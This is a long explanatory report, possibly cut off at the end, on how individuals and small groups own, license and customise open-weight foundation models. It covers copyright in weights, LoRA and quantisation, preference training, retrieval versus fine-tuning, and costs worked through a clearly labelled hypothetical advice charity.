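# Ownership and customisation of foundation models by individuals and small groups

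## What does it mean to own and customise a foundation model?

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks, such as drafting letters, writing computer code or producing images. ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. Developing a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, so only a few well-funded organisations do it. Some of them publish the finished model for anyone to download. A person, an association, a small firm or a local community (here called a "small group") can then run it privately and retrain it. It is harder to say whether the group then owns the model, because people use "own" to mean at least three different things.

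### How a model becomes a file

Foundation models are neural networks, which are programs that pass information through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that expresses its strength. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so people don't set the weights by hand.

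Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training comes next and needs less computing but a great deal of human labour. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, and they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they do not. Many of a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful acts, come from this stage. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other software to models such as GPT-5. Some safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, are in that added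 software, so a person who downloads only a model does not get them.

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, paraphrase the contents of a file of weights as an instruction that matrix number 5 in layer 3 should contain the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on. At two bytes per weight, a model with four billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and making one takes only a download, however much the developer spent on training.

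In this report, the base model is whatever model a group starts from, and the upstream developer is the organisation that trained it. The upstream developer may already have post-trained the base model, although engineers often reserve that term for the product of pre-training alone. A customised model is the base model together with the group's own changes.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

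Developers differ greatly in how much of a finished model they release. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text through an interface, puts it through a hidden procedure and returns text. Customers cannot see whether that procedure uses one language model or several, or whether there is further processing before and after. The paper defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, its tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model works on), a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts a model as open if its weights are available, because anyone with the skill and hardware can then alter it without asking permission.

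People often call such models "open source", but most of them don't release everything the term implies. According to *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), the research collective EleutherAI was the first to apply the term to a foundation model. Its release of GPT-NeoX-20B included the training code and data as well as the weights. Later releases were still called open source but left out much of this material.

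The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has since written a definition for AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition calls this description "data information" and does not require the developer to release all the data itself. Some critics think this betrays the idea of open source, because without the full data nobody can reproduce the model or check every claim about it. The Open Source Initiative replies that medical records and much Indigenous knowledge cannot lawfully or properly be shared, and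 that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

Even the softer rule excludes most well-known models. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe the definition requires. (The ten-point checklist printed with this finding comes from the older software definition, which has no data requirement, but the finding itself concerns the newer one.) Some models outside the sixteen, including OLMo, do provide the recipe, but most people download other models.

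*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares open weights to a finished artifact without its blueprint. A small group with only the weights can alter the model, but it cannot look up what went into it or rebuild it with different data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (August 2026) points out that the upstream developer's decisions then become everyone's defaults, and that this effect is concentrated in about 200 models, which account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, the largest hub for sharing models.

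Openness is a matter of degree. A framework that Mozilla helped to write, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, grades data, code, weights and documentation separately, so a model can score well on one and badly on another.

### A ladder of control

A group has several options between typing a request into a chatbot and training a model from scratch. Each step towards training its own model brings some benefit but also more work.

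| Rung | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a hosted chatbot | The provider; the group changes only its instructions | The provider | The provider |
| Fine-tuning on a provider's servers | The group, within the options on offer, and the provider | The provider | The provider |
| Open weights on rented machines | The group | The landlord can end the service, but nobody can recall weights the group has downloaded | The group sees the weights, though rarely the training data |
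| Open weights on the group's own machine | The group | Only the group | The same as on rented machines |
| A base model of the group's own | The group, including its pre-training | Only the group, until it publishes the weights | The group, in full |

At the most basic level of customisation, a group writes instructions in plain language, and the provider's software passes them to the model along with each question. In January 2024 a political action committee backing Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president, was using an OpenAI model to run a "clone" of him that talked to voters. Henderson and Lemley recount that OpenAI banned the developer's account, citing its usage policies. The committee had no copy of the model to use instead. Customers who follow the rules also lose access when a provider retires a model, though with more warning. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 and o3 for shutdown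 on December 11, 2026. The group can keep its instructions, which are only text, and paste them into another provider's product, but a different model may follow them differently.

Fine-tuning on a provider's servers is a deeper form of customisation. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private variant of the model on them and keeps it on its own machines. OpenAI offered this for years but is now phasing it out. Since May 7, 2026 it has refused fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on January 6, 2027 its remaining active customers will lose the ability to start new jobs. Existing variants will work until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on January 14, 2027, three months after OpenAI gave notice. Customers will then lose their variants, though they will keep their training examples. Google and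 Anthropic still sold managed fine-tuning in 2026 (Anthropic through Amazon's cloud), according to Tessl, a software vendor, but their customers also depend on the provider's decision to keep offering it.

A group using open weights on rented machines picks a published model and pays to use someone else's chips. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes one such service, for models with between four billion and a trillion weights. The customer keeps its data and training program on its own machines and sends commands to the company's servers, which do the computing and store the results. Crusoe, a cloud company, goes further by giving the customer the tuned weights as a file in a standard format that can be run anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). Both accounts come from the sellers, so the ease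 they promise deserves some doubt. Downloading the weights matters because it lets a group change providers if prices rise or the company goes bankrupt, which may be impossible if the only copy is on the company's server.

People who run a model's weights on their own machine do not depend on a provider for continued access. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the handset. This tool is modest compared with a chatbot, but no company can switch it off, because it never contacts a server. Developers also cannot recall a model once they have published its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that open weights come with "no undo button" if they are misused, but this also means that a group that has built its work on a model can keep using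 it.

A group has the most control when it trains its own base model, because it chooses the data as well as the later adjustments. Mozilla gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Few small groups could do the same, but smaller or more specialised models are more feasible. A Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, for example, has been building speech models for its own language.

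The Swiss case also shows how small groups differ from national AI programmes. Mozilla counted twelve new national AI strategies in the year before its July 2026 report, and 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. A government can buy supercomputers and pass laws, but a choir, a union branch or a firm of ten people can do neither, and nearly always has to start from a model that somebody else trained. That model might well be a national one. The group would still be dependent, but on a public body's choices instead of a company's, which may be an improvement.

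### Three senses of ownership

The ladder combines three things that a careful buyer would want to keep separate. The first is possession of the file. The second is legal right, which covers what the law and the licence allow the holder to do with the weights, and whether the holder can stop others from doing the same. The third is control over behaviour, which is the power to decide how the model answers and to hold it to group standards, the rules, values and quality criteria that the group has chosen.

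A group can possess a model's file, have the legal right to use it, or control its behaviour without having the other two. In March 2023 Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites that were hosting its Llama model. Henderson and Lemley report that it eventually gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests. The people who kept those copies possessed the full model, whatever their legal position. The customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has a valid contract and some control over the model's behaviour, but no file. A group with both the file and a generous licence may still have little control over the model's behaviour if it lacks the skill to retrain the model or cannot find the cause of an unwanted behaviour.

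Sellers seldom say which sense of ownership they mean. A Crusoe executive promises customers "the guarantee that your data and weights stay yours", which concerns the file and the contract. Mozilla, reporting on its 2026 survey, separates licensing terms, which 31% of buyers prioritised, from ownership, which 26% prioritised. In the legal sense of ownership the two are largely the same, because most groups hold their base model only under a licence.

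### Licences, and whether the law stands behind them

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) finds that open-weight licences frequently let outside firms run the model commercially, often without a fee, host it where they like, build it into other services and fine-tune it. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT come from ordinary software and impose few conditions beyond keeping the copyright and licence notices. Half of the ten most used open models have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, although an approved licence alone does not make a model fully open source.

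Restrictive licences add conditions on who may use the model and for what:

- Some developers cap the number of users that a business may serve for free.
- The OpenRAIL licences, common among image models, list forbidden uses, and the giving of medical advice is one of them.
- Stability AI bars users of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from using it to create or improve any other foundational generative model.
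- Meta had a similar rule for Llama 2. It dropped the rule with Llama 3.1 and asked instead that the names of derived models begin with "Llama".

A patients' association that wants a health adviser would therefore benefit from reading the licence before the benchmark scores. The terms can be more favourable for changes the group makes itself. Under Meta's Llama 3 licence, users own any modifications they make, as between them and Meta, while Meta keeps its rights in the original.

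Software licences also fit models awkwardly. Apache 2.0, for example, refers to source code and object code, and weights are not clearly either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a rewritten version that names trained weights and lists fine-tuning, adaptation and model merging as ways to make a derivative.

It is also unclear whether anyone holds copyright in weights at all. A software licence can be enforced because copying without permission infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that in the United States weights probably have no such protection. Copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the method, an automated process sets the individual numbers. The weights are also functional, and copyright does not extend to methods of operation. Courts do protect object code,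 the ones and zeros of a compiled program, which no human reads or writes either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights are not. Their case is persuasive but untested. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether a trainer's choices of data, algorithm and settings might amount to authorship, and the Open Source Initiative takes no position.

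A separate dispute concerns the people who wrote the training data. If a model can reproduce a novel, its weights may count as a copy of that novel or as a work derived from it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that the US statute does not settle the question, and notes that the statute's definition of a copy, read literally, contradicts itself. If courts decide that weights can be copies, a group that downloads a model might be copying protected books without knowing it.

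Enforcement is weak in any case. A provider that hosts its model can close an account, but a developer that has released weights must first discover a breach and then go to court. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over its responsible-use terms. A small group therefore has more freedom in practice than its licence suggests, but it also has little protection for its own tuned weights, which are produced by the same automated process. If Meta has no copyright in Llama, a village that fine-tunes Llama on its archives probably has none in the result, and if the weights leaked, it would have to rely on whatever contracts it had signed.

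## How is an existing model changed?

A village that wants a model to answer questions about its archives can have a program look up the relevant pages and pass them to the model with each question, which may make training unnecessary. Training usually helps more if the village wants the model to write in a certain style or sort letters the way its clerk does. The table lists the main methods, roughly from lightest to heaviest. Merging comes last because it needs models that somebody has already trained, although the merging itself takes little computing.

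| Method | What the group supplies | What changes | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | A page or so of text, perhaps with a few sample answers | The text the model receives | All the weights |
| Retrieval | Its own documents, in searchable form | The text the model receives, which differs with each question | All the weights |
| Adapter | Hundreds or thousands of worked examples | A small set of added weights | The base model |
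| Full fine-tuning | The same kind of examples | Potentially every weight | The architecture |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, with the better one marked | An adapter or all the weights | The base model, if the group trains an adapter |
| Merging | Two or more related models, and no new examples | The weights, by arithmetic | The architecture |

### Instructions and retrieval

Written instructions work because a language model predicts each word from all the text before it, so extra text at the front affects everything that follows. A group can describe the tone it wants, list topics to avoid and paste in a few sample answers. If the group deletes the instructions, the model behaves as it did before. The instructions take up part of the limited amount of text that a model can process at once.

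Training does not always beat written instructions. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained small models of 400 million weights to label chatbot requests as safe or unsafe, and compared them with a model of 8 billion weights that had only written instructions. The small models scored higher on requests like those in their training data. However, they scored 8 to 23 percentage points lower than the larger model on deliberate attempts to trick a chatbot, and they flagged 27–66% of harmless requests that looked harmful, against 2–3% for the larger model. Because the models also differed in size, the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Still, a group with a modest budget may well face this choice, and it can try written instructions in an afternoon.

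Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model passages from the group's documents. A program first cuts the documents into passages. A small network called an embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the program converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and sends them to the model with the question. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, supplied five or ten passages per question, depending on the model.

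If a by-law changes, the group replaces one file without retraining anything. Users can also check an answer against the passages it is based on, an advantage that *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) stresses. The weak point is the search. If it returns the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) warns.

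### Training on worked examples

Supervised fine-tuning needs pairs of requests and good answers. A group can write them, collect them from its files or have another model draft them. Stanford researchers used the last method in March 2023 for Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. They used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, as the programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog at the time.

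The training program feeds in a request and goes through the sample answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point it notes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. For an answer of n tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The program then adjusts the trainable weights slightly to lower the loss, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustments. Programs often leave the request's tokens out of the sum so that the model is trained only to produce answers.

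Training on new examples improves a model more than repeating old ones. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used data from four customers of Baseten, the AI company they work for. Training once on 10,000 examples gave a lower loss on unseen text than training twice on 5,000. New examples worked better than repetition in all 12 comparisons, lowering the loss by 16% on average. With 5,000 examples, the loss on unseen text began to rise after about two passes. A group with only a few hundred examples would therefore gain more from writing new ones than from training for longer.

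### Adapters

Most groups do not adjust every weight. They train an adapter, usually of a kind called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which researchers introduced in 2021. A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W that it adapts and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The correction BA has the same dimensions as W, but far fewer numbers determine it. Similarly, one column of twelve numbers and one row of twelve determine all 144 entries of a twelve-by-twelve multiplication table. Such a table has rank 1, and adding r tables of this kind gives a matrix of rank at most r.

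If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the program trains 131,072 values, 0.78% as many as W holds. It also multiplies BA by a constant, α/r, which sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

Fine-tuning can work with so few numbers because it mostly adjusts how a model combines things it has already learned. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that for a given task, a model with 175 billion weights may need adjusting in fewer than 10,000 independent directions. Practitioners still train more values than this to leave a margin. O'Neill and his co-authors at Baseten recommend rank 64, with adapters on every large matrix. In their tests, this meant training 3.1–12.6%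 as many values as the models had weights. Ranks 8 and 16 did slightly worse, and rank 128 brought almost no further gain.

An adapter is a separate file, so a group can remove it, share it or swap it for another. According to Willison, Apple ran one small model on its phones in 2024 with different adapters for tasks such as summarising and proofreading. An adapter leaves the base model file unchanged, but it can greatly change the model's behaviour, including in ways its makers did not intend.

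### Quantisation

LoRA reduces the number of values to train, but the frozen base model still has to fit in memory. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, or 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Processing text takes additional memory, and training takes even more.

Quantisation saves memory by rounding a model's weights. Four bits can distinguish only 16 levels, so the program divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block and replaces every weight with the nearest level. A common format, NF4, places the levels closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Rounding always loses some detail, but the loss can be small enough not to matter. Apple said it had compressed its phone model to an average of under 4 bits per weight without losing quality, though this was its own assessment.

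In 2023 Dettmers and colleagues combined the two ideas in QLoRA, which kept the base model frozen at 4 bits and trained a LoRA adapter at higher precision. This made it possible to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single graphics card. The job needed a professional card, because the weights alone take up 32.5 GB at 4 bits and the largest consumer cards of the time had 24 GB. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* wrongly calls the card a "consumer GPU".

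Groups still work this way. In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, Cersosimo (2026) compressed five models with between 135 million and 3 billion weights to 4 bits and trained adapters on them, using a setup designed for one modest data-centre card. The adapters used DoRA, a refinement of LoRA that handles the size and direction of each change separately. On 108 multiple-choice questions held out for testing, the largest model gained 26.85 percentage points and the smallest 5.55. The gains on real work would probably be smaller, because a script generated all the questions from 158 stems, so many test questions must have resembled the training ones. Groups with enough memory can skip the compression, as Sturm and colleagues did when they trained their LoRA adapters on models kept at 16 bits.

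### Full fine-tuning, and whether it is worth the trouble

Full fine-tuning uses the same examples and the same loss but lets the program change every weight, so it must store extra numbers for each one, such as running averages of past adjustments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb of more than 560 GB of memory for a model with 70 billion weights. LoRA needs 145 GB for the same model, including 140 GB for the frozen weights. Fully fine-tuning the largest models is difficult even for well-equipped teams. When Leonard Lin and Adam Lensenmayer did this with the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 for Japanese in 2025, the model barely fitted in memory even after they had used every memory-saving method they could find. They knew of only three other groups that had published a full fine-tune of that model.

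LoRA also saves computation, though less dramatically. For each N-by-N matrix, a step of full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications: N² to produce the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers and N² to calculate the weight changes. LoRA skips the last N² for W but adds 6Nr for its own small matrices. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA needs about 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

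Researchers disagreed for years about how much worse LoRA performs than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, reported that it usually performs just as well. The company fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of worked reasoning. It tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every case. High-rank adapters reduced the loss as fast as full fine-tuning did if they covered all the layers and the dataset was not too large for them. Adapters on the attention layers alone, which the original LoRA paper recommended, did clearly worse. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning in some tests when each update used many examples.

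A small group's dataset should rarely be too large for an adapter. Thinking Machines Lab cites research showing that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token. A rank-1 adapter on the 8-billion-weight Llama has 3 million values, so a rank-16 adapter has about 48 million and could in principle store the information in roughly 96 million tokens. That limit is generous, because the 2-bit figure assumes very long training, but 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each total only 2.5 million tokens, which is far below it.

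Thinking Machines Lab sells fine-tuning as a service, so it has an interest in the result. Hugging Face's guide, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, gives instructions for repeating the experiments. The Baseten study is another check, though Baseten has an interest too. It compared the two methods on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, using 5,000 examples from each of the four customers. In 72 matched comparisons, the loss from full fine-tuning was always equal to or lower than LoRA's, but the margin was small, and LoRA kept a median of 98% of the improvement. When another AI model graded the answers, LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning.

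Differences in learning rate may explain much of the older disagreement. LoRA works best with a much higher rate than full fine-tuning, about 10 times higher according to Thinking Machines Lab and about 33 times according to O'Neill and colleagues. In the safety-labelling experiment, full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points when Alderete and colleagues used customary rates. On one of their two models, an encoder (a type built to analyse text, not write it), the gap closed when they searched for the best rate for each method. They did not repeat the search on the other model. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate, so a beginner who copies a rate from a guide to full fine-tuning will probably get a poor adapter.

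Full fine-tuning can still outperform adapters. In a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, and on long training runs even rank 256 did not catch up. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports that a speech recogniser got 25.60% of words wrong after full fine-tuning and 26.28% with LoRA. But the full run used about twice as many hours of speech and went through them twice, which could account for the difference. The adapter took up 640 MB and the full model 3.1 GB. For most small groups, a gap of this size in accuracy would not justify the extra memory.

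### Preference training

A tenants' association may struggle to write perfect answers but can quickly say which of two drafts it prefers. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord may enter the flat tomorrow. One draft explains that the law usually requires notice, asks where the tenant lives and suggests getting the request in writing. The other says the landlord owns the flat and can enter at any time. The association marks the first as better, and the question and the two marked drafts form one training example.

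Developers used to turn such judgements into training by building a second model to score answers and then running reinforcement learning, in which a program generates many answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the second model. For a question x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, its loss is

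L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β is often about 0.1, and a higher value keeps the model closer to its starting point.

At the start, π and π₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the model is 7.4 times as likely to produce the careful answer as it was at the start, and one-twentieth as likely to produce the careless one. The logarithms are then about 2 and −3, and their difference is 5, which multiplied by 0.1 gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.62, the loss falls to 0.47.

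The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Groups therefore commonly start with supervised fine-tuning on good answers and then refine the result with DPO. DPO works with either full fine-tuning or an adapter. With an adapter, the program can compute π₀ by switching the adapter off, so it needs no second copy of the model. Some of the judgements can come from another model that follows a written list of principles.

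Reinforcement learning remains useful where a program can check answers automatically, as in mathematics, and LoRA suits it well. Thinking Machines Lab found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning there. Each attempt yields only about one bit of information, which is whether it succeeded. In one test, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems supplied 320,000 bits, and the smallest adapter had 3 million values to store them in. LoRA also changes the model less than full fine-tuning does. In the reinforcement-learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), it changed the weights by about a seventh as much and did not change the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back.

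### Merging

Two models derived from the same base model have matching grids of weights, so a program can combine them by arithmetic. One simple method is to subtract the base model's weights from those of a trained version and add the difference, or a fraction of it, to another version. A group can also merge a LoRA adapter into its base model permanently by adding BA to W, after which the adapter requires no extra computation when the model runs.

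Training a chat model on plain documents can damage its ability to follow instructions, and restoring that ability takes another expensive round of training. *DKL* (2026), by researchers at IBM and the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, uses merging to get round this common problem. The researchers take the raw version of the model, from before its developer taught it to follow instructions, and train it on the documents. They then merge the result into the chat version. By their own assessment, the merged model gains the new knowledge and still follows instructions. A group that tries merging would have to test the outcome, because changes made for different purposes can interfere with each other.

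### Should a group train facts in or look them up?

Fine-tuning teaches a model style better than it teaches facts. Ted Sanders of OpenAI advised customers in 2023 to use it for specialised tasks and styles, and compared putting facts in the prompt to taking an exam with open notes. Later that year, Ross Lazerowitz fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 140,000 of his own workplace messages. When he asked it for a 500-word blog post, it replied that it would work on that in the morning, because it had picked up how he responds to requests and not much else.

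Retrieval also beats fine-tuning for facts in better-controlled tests, with some exceptions. Sturm and colleagues, most of them at BMW, tested two OpenAI models and two Llama models on questions about car manuals and internal reports of vehicle faults. They ran each model unaltered, with fine-tuning, with retrieval, and with both. Retrieval consistently gave more correct answers than fine-tuning, and it brought the Llama models up to the level of the more expensive OpenAI ones.

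The researchers also calculated the average cost of a correct answer, which is G/S if one attempt costs G and succeeds with probability S. They added the cost of a person checking each answer and of finding the answer by hand when the user gives up. Retrieval cost more per attempt but was cheapest overall because it left people with less to do. On the fault reports, one unaltered model cost $1.43 per solved question, more than the $1 they assumed for having a person do the work. The test design may favour retrieval somewhat, because an OpenAI model wrote each question from a single passage, which is the easiest case for a search.

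*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested older models with about 7 billion weights on four-option questions about events of 2024, which came after the models' training. One of them, Mistral-7B, scored 28% unaltered, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training it on articles about the events raised its score only to 32%, while retrieval raised it to 65% and supervised fine-tuning to 81%. But the supervised fine-tuning used thousands of questions in the same multiple-choice format as the test questions and written from the same passages. A village with a shelf of minutes has text to train on but no such questions, so the 32% is the more relevant figure.

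Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) showed that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly and, as they learn them, give more false answers to questions they could previously get right. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about fictional people, then fine-tuned it on questions in which one kind of fact, such as where a person studied, was entirely new. The model's accuracy on facts of that kind that it had already learned fell by more than half. The drop was smaller when the new facts were mixed with familiar ones, and adding a few familiar facts near the end of training reversed much of it.

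Training can outperform retrieval if it uses enough generated text. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, used a large model to rewrite a collection of stories many times and generate questions and answers about them. They then trained an 8-billion-weight model on up to 700 million tokens of this material, about 400 times the length of the originals. It beat retrieval by a relative 4.4% on a reading comprehension test. They estimate that a 14-billion-weight model needs generated text 102 times the length of the original to match retrieval, and that a 1.7-billion-weight model needs 813 times. *SPA* (2026) uses a similar method and generated about 350 times the source text in one experiment. Few small groups would generate this much text for a gain of a few per cent, particularly if their documents change every month.

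Combining training with retrieval looks more promising. Han and colleagues' trained models improved further when they could also retrieve text, beating retrieval alone by an average of 9.1%. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also reports that training documents into the weights does not reliably beat showing the model the text, but that doing both works best. Irrelevant passages also misled the combined version less. A group can therefore start with retrieval and add training if its tests show that the answers still fall short.

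## What does it cost, and how good is the result?

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes very little computing. Small groups spend most of their money and time preparing the examples, testing whether the training helped and maintaining the model once people use it. The result's quality depends heavily on the base model, and the best open-weight models are too large for most groups to run.

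### An invented example: the advice charity

A hypothetical charity that advises people on debt, housing and benefits fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion weights on 3,000 answers that its advisers have checked. Each answer is 500 tokens long, and training goes through the set three times. All figures about the charity, including its wages, are made up.

The program processes 3,000 × 500 × 3 = 4.5 million tokens. Full fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight for each token: the three multiplications described earlier, each with an addition. The total is

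6 × 8 billion × 4.5 million ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

A card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, a cautious figure for a data-centre card, would finish the training in 36 minutes. Training an adapter instead would take about a third less time, though processing the clients' questions along with the answers would add some. Trying ten different settings would take the charity about six hours on the same card.

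Checking the answers takes far longer. At ten minutes each, 3,000 answers take 500 hours, or about 14 weeks of one adviser's full-time work. If an adviser costs $30 an hour, the charity spends $15,000. A training run would cost that much only if the card rented for about $25,000 an hour.

The charity also has to test the model. Suppose it sets aside 300 questions, has the model answer them before and after training, and asks two advisers to mark every answer. At ten minutes per marking, this takes another 200 hours and costs $6,000. Even then, if the model gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the charity could easily miss a real improvement of two or three points. Published studies have the same problem. In the tests by Cersosimo, the smallest model's gain is six more correct answers out of 108.

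The charity could save time by checking fewer answers. Checking 500 would take 83 hours, though the model would probably learn less. The charity could also skip training and rely on written instructions and retrieval, which need no worked examples. It would still have to do the testing, and repeat at least some of it whenever it changed the base model or the law changed.

### Running the model for a year

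Suppose the advisers ask the model 50 questions a day on 250 working days, or 12,500 a year. Each question, with its instructions and retrieved passages, is 3,000 tokens long, and each answer is 500. The yearly total is 37.5 million input tokens and 6.25 million output tokens. The table shows what this workload would cost at the prices listed in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* as of August 2026.

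| Hosted model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Charity's bill for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, introductory price | $0.75 | $3.75 | $52 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, from January 1, 2027 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $2.00 | $12.00 | $150 |

These bills could be higher, because Google also charges for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per question, the bill for the Pro model would be $450, the price of 15 hours of an adviser's time.

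Renting a card is poor value for so few questions, because the charity would pay for it even while it sat idle. To beat the $150 bill, a card running all 8,760 hours of the year would have to cost less than two cents an hour, or less than 7.5 cents if the charity rented it only for 2,000 office hours. Data-centre cards cost far more than that.

Companies that host models can charge so little partly because they answer many customers at once. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found that a data-centre card running a model with 8 billion weights used 6,449 joules per question when answering one at a time and 548 when answering 64 at a time. A charity with 50 questions a day will seldom have two to answer at once, so it would get little of this energy saving by running its own model.

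Buying a computer avoids the rent, and the electricity costs little. The measurements in the same study imply that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, uses about 17,000 joules per question on an Apple desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. The charity's 12,500 questions would therefore use about 59 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than $20 at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. This counts only the graphics processor, so the true figure is higher. But a desktop with that much memory costs much more than the $600 or so that the charity would pay Google over four years at the Pro model's price without reasoning. Somebody must also keep the machine running, which at two hours a week would cost about $3,000 a year in wages.

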